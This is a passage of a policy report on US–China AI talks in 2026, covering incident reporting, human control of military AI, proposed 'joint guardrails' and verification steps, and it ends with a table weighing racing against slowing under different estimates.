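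When Xi visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

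Paul Triolo told VOA that to use an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. The reporting rules might be more valuable than the channel, because neither government can slow down companies whose problems it doesn't know about.

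In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

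The military understanding has no agreed text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but gave no specific limits on military systems. The same article adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If both armies kept the new promise, it would reduce the risk of accidental war during a race without slowing the race.

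On 20 November Trump went further and said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for him, but reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen a few days earlier he had called the technology almost completely good, but added that "we have to watch it".

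These announcements deserve about as much weight as Xi's speech on loss of control, but they make it easier for officials in both countries to work on the subject. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A date for negotiations or a list of topics from that meeting would be better evidence than the announcements.

A realistic start would build on existing talks. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods, without committing either side to a slowdown. Unofficial contacts could help with the technical work. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, according to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part. The governments could then tell each other about very large training runs, let inspectors count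 chips at a few sites, and agree on limits only after the inspections had worked. At each step, each government would learn something about the other's caution and could stop if the results were bad.

### Which estimates favour which option

No single estimate settles the choice, and a government may find that its estimates point in different directions.

| Estimate | Favours a national race | Favours a government project | Favours slowing alone | Favours conditional slowing |
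|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk in a race | Low | Moderate, and much lower under state control | High | Moderate or high |
| The lead | Short, and speed would lengthen it | Long over the rival, but short between domestic companies | Long and secure | One that both sides could accept freezing |
| A safe rival victory | Very bad | Very bad | Tolerable | Bad, but an agreement makes it less likely |
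| The rival's response to restraint | It would hurry anyway | It would hurry anyway | It would relax or stay behind | It would slow down if it could check the home side |
| Risk of a preventive attack on the leader | Low | Low, even against one large project | High | High |
| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Low | Low | Makes little difference | High |
| Danger that leaders at home misuse AI | High for a single project, lower with several companies | Low, because oversight would work | Makes little difference | High if one country wins outright |
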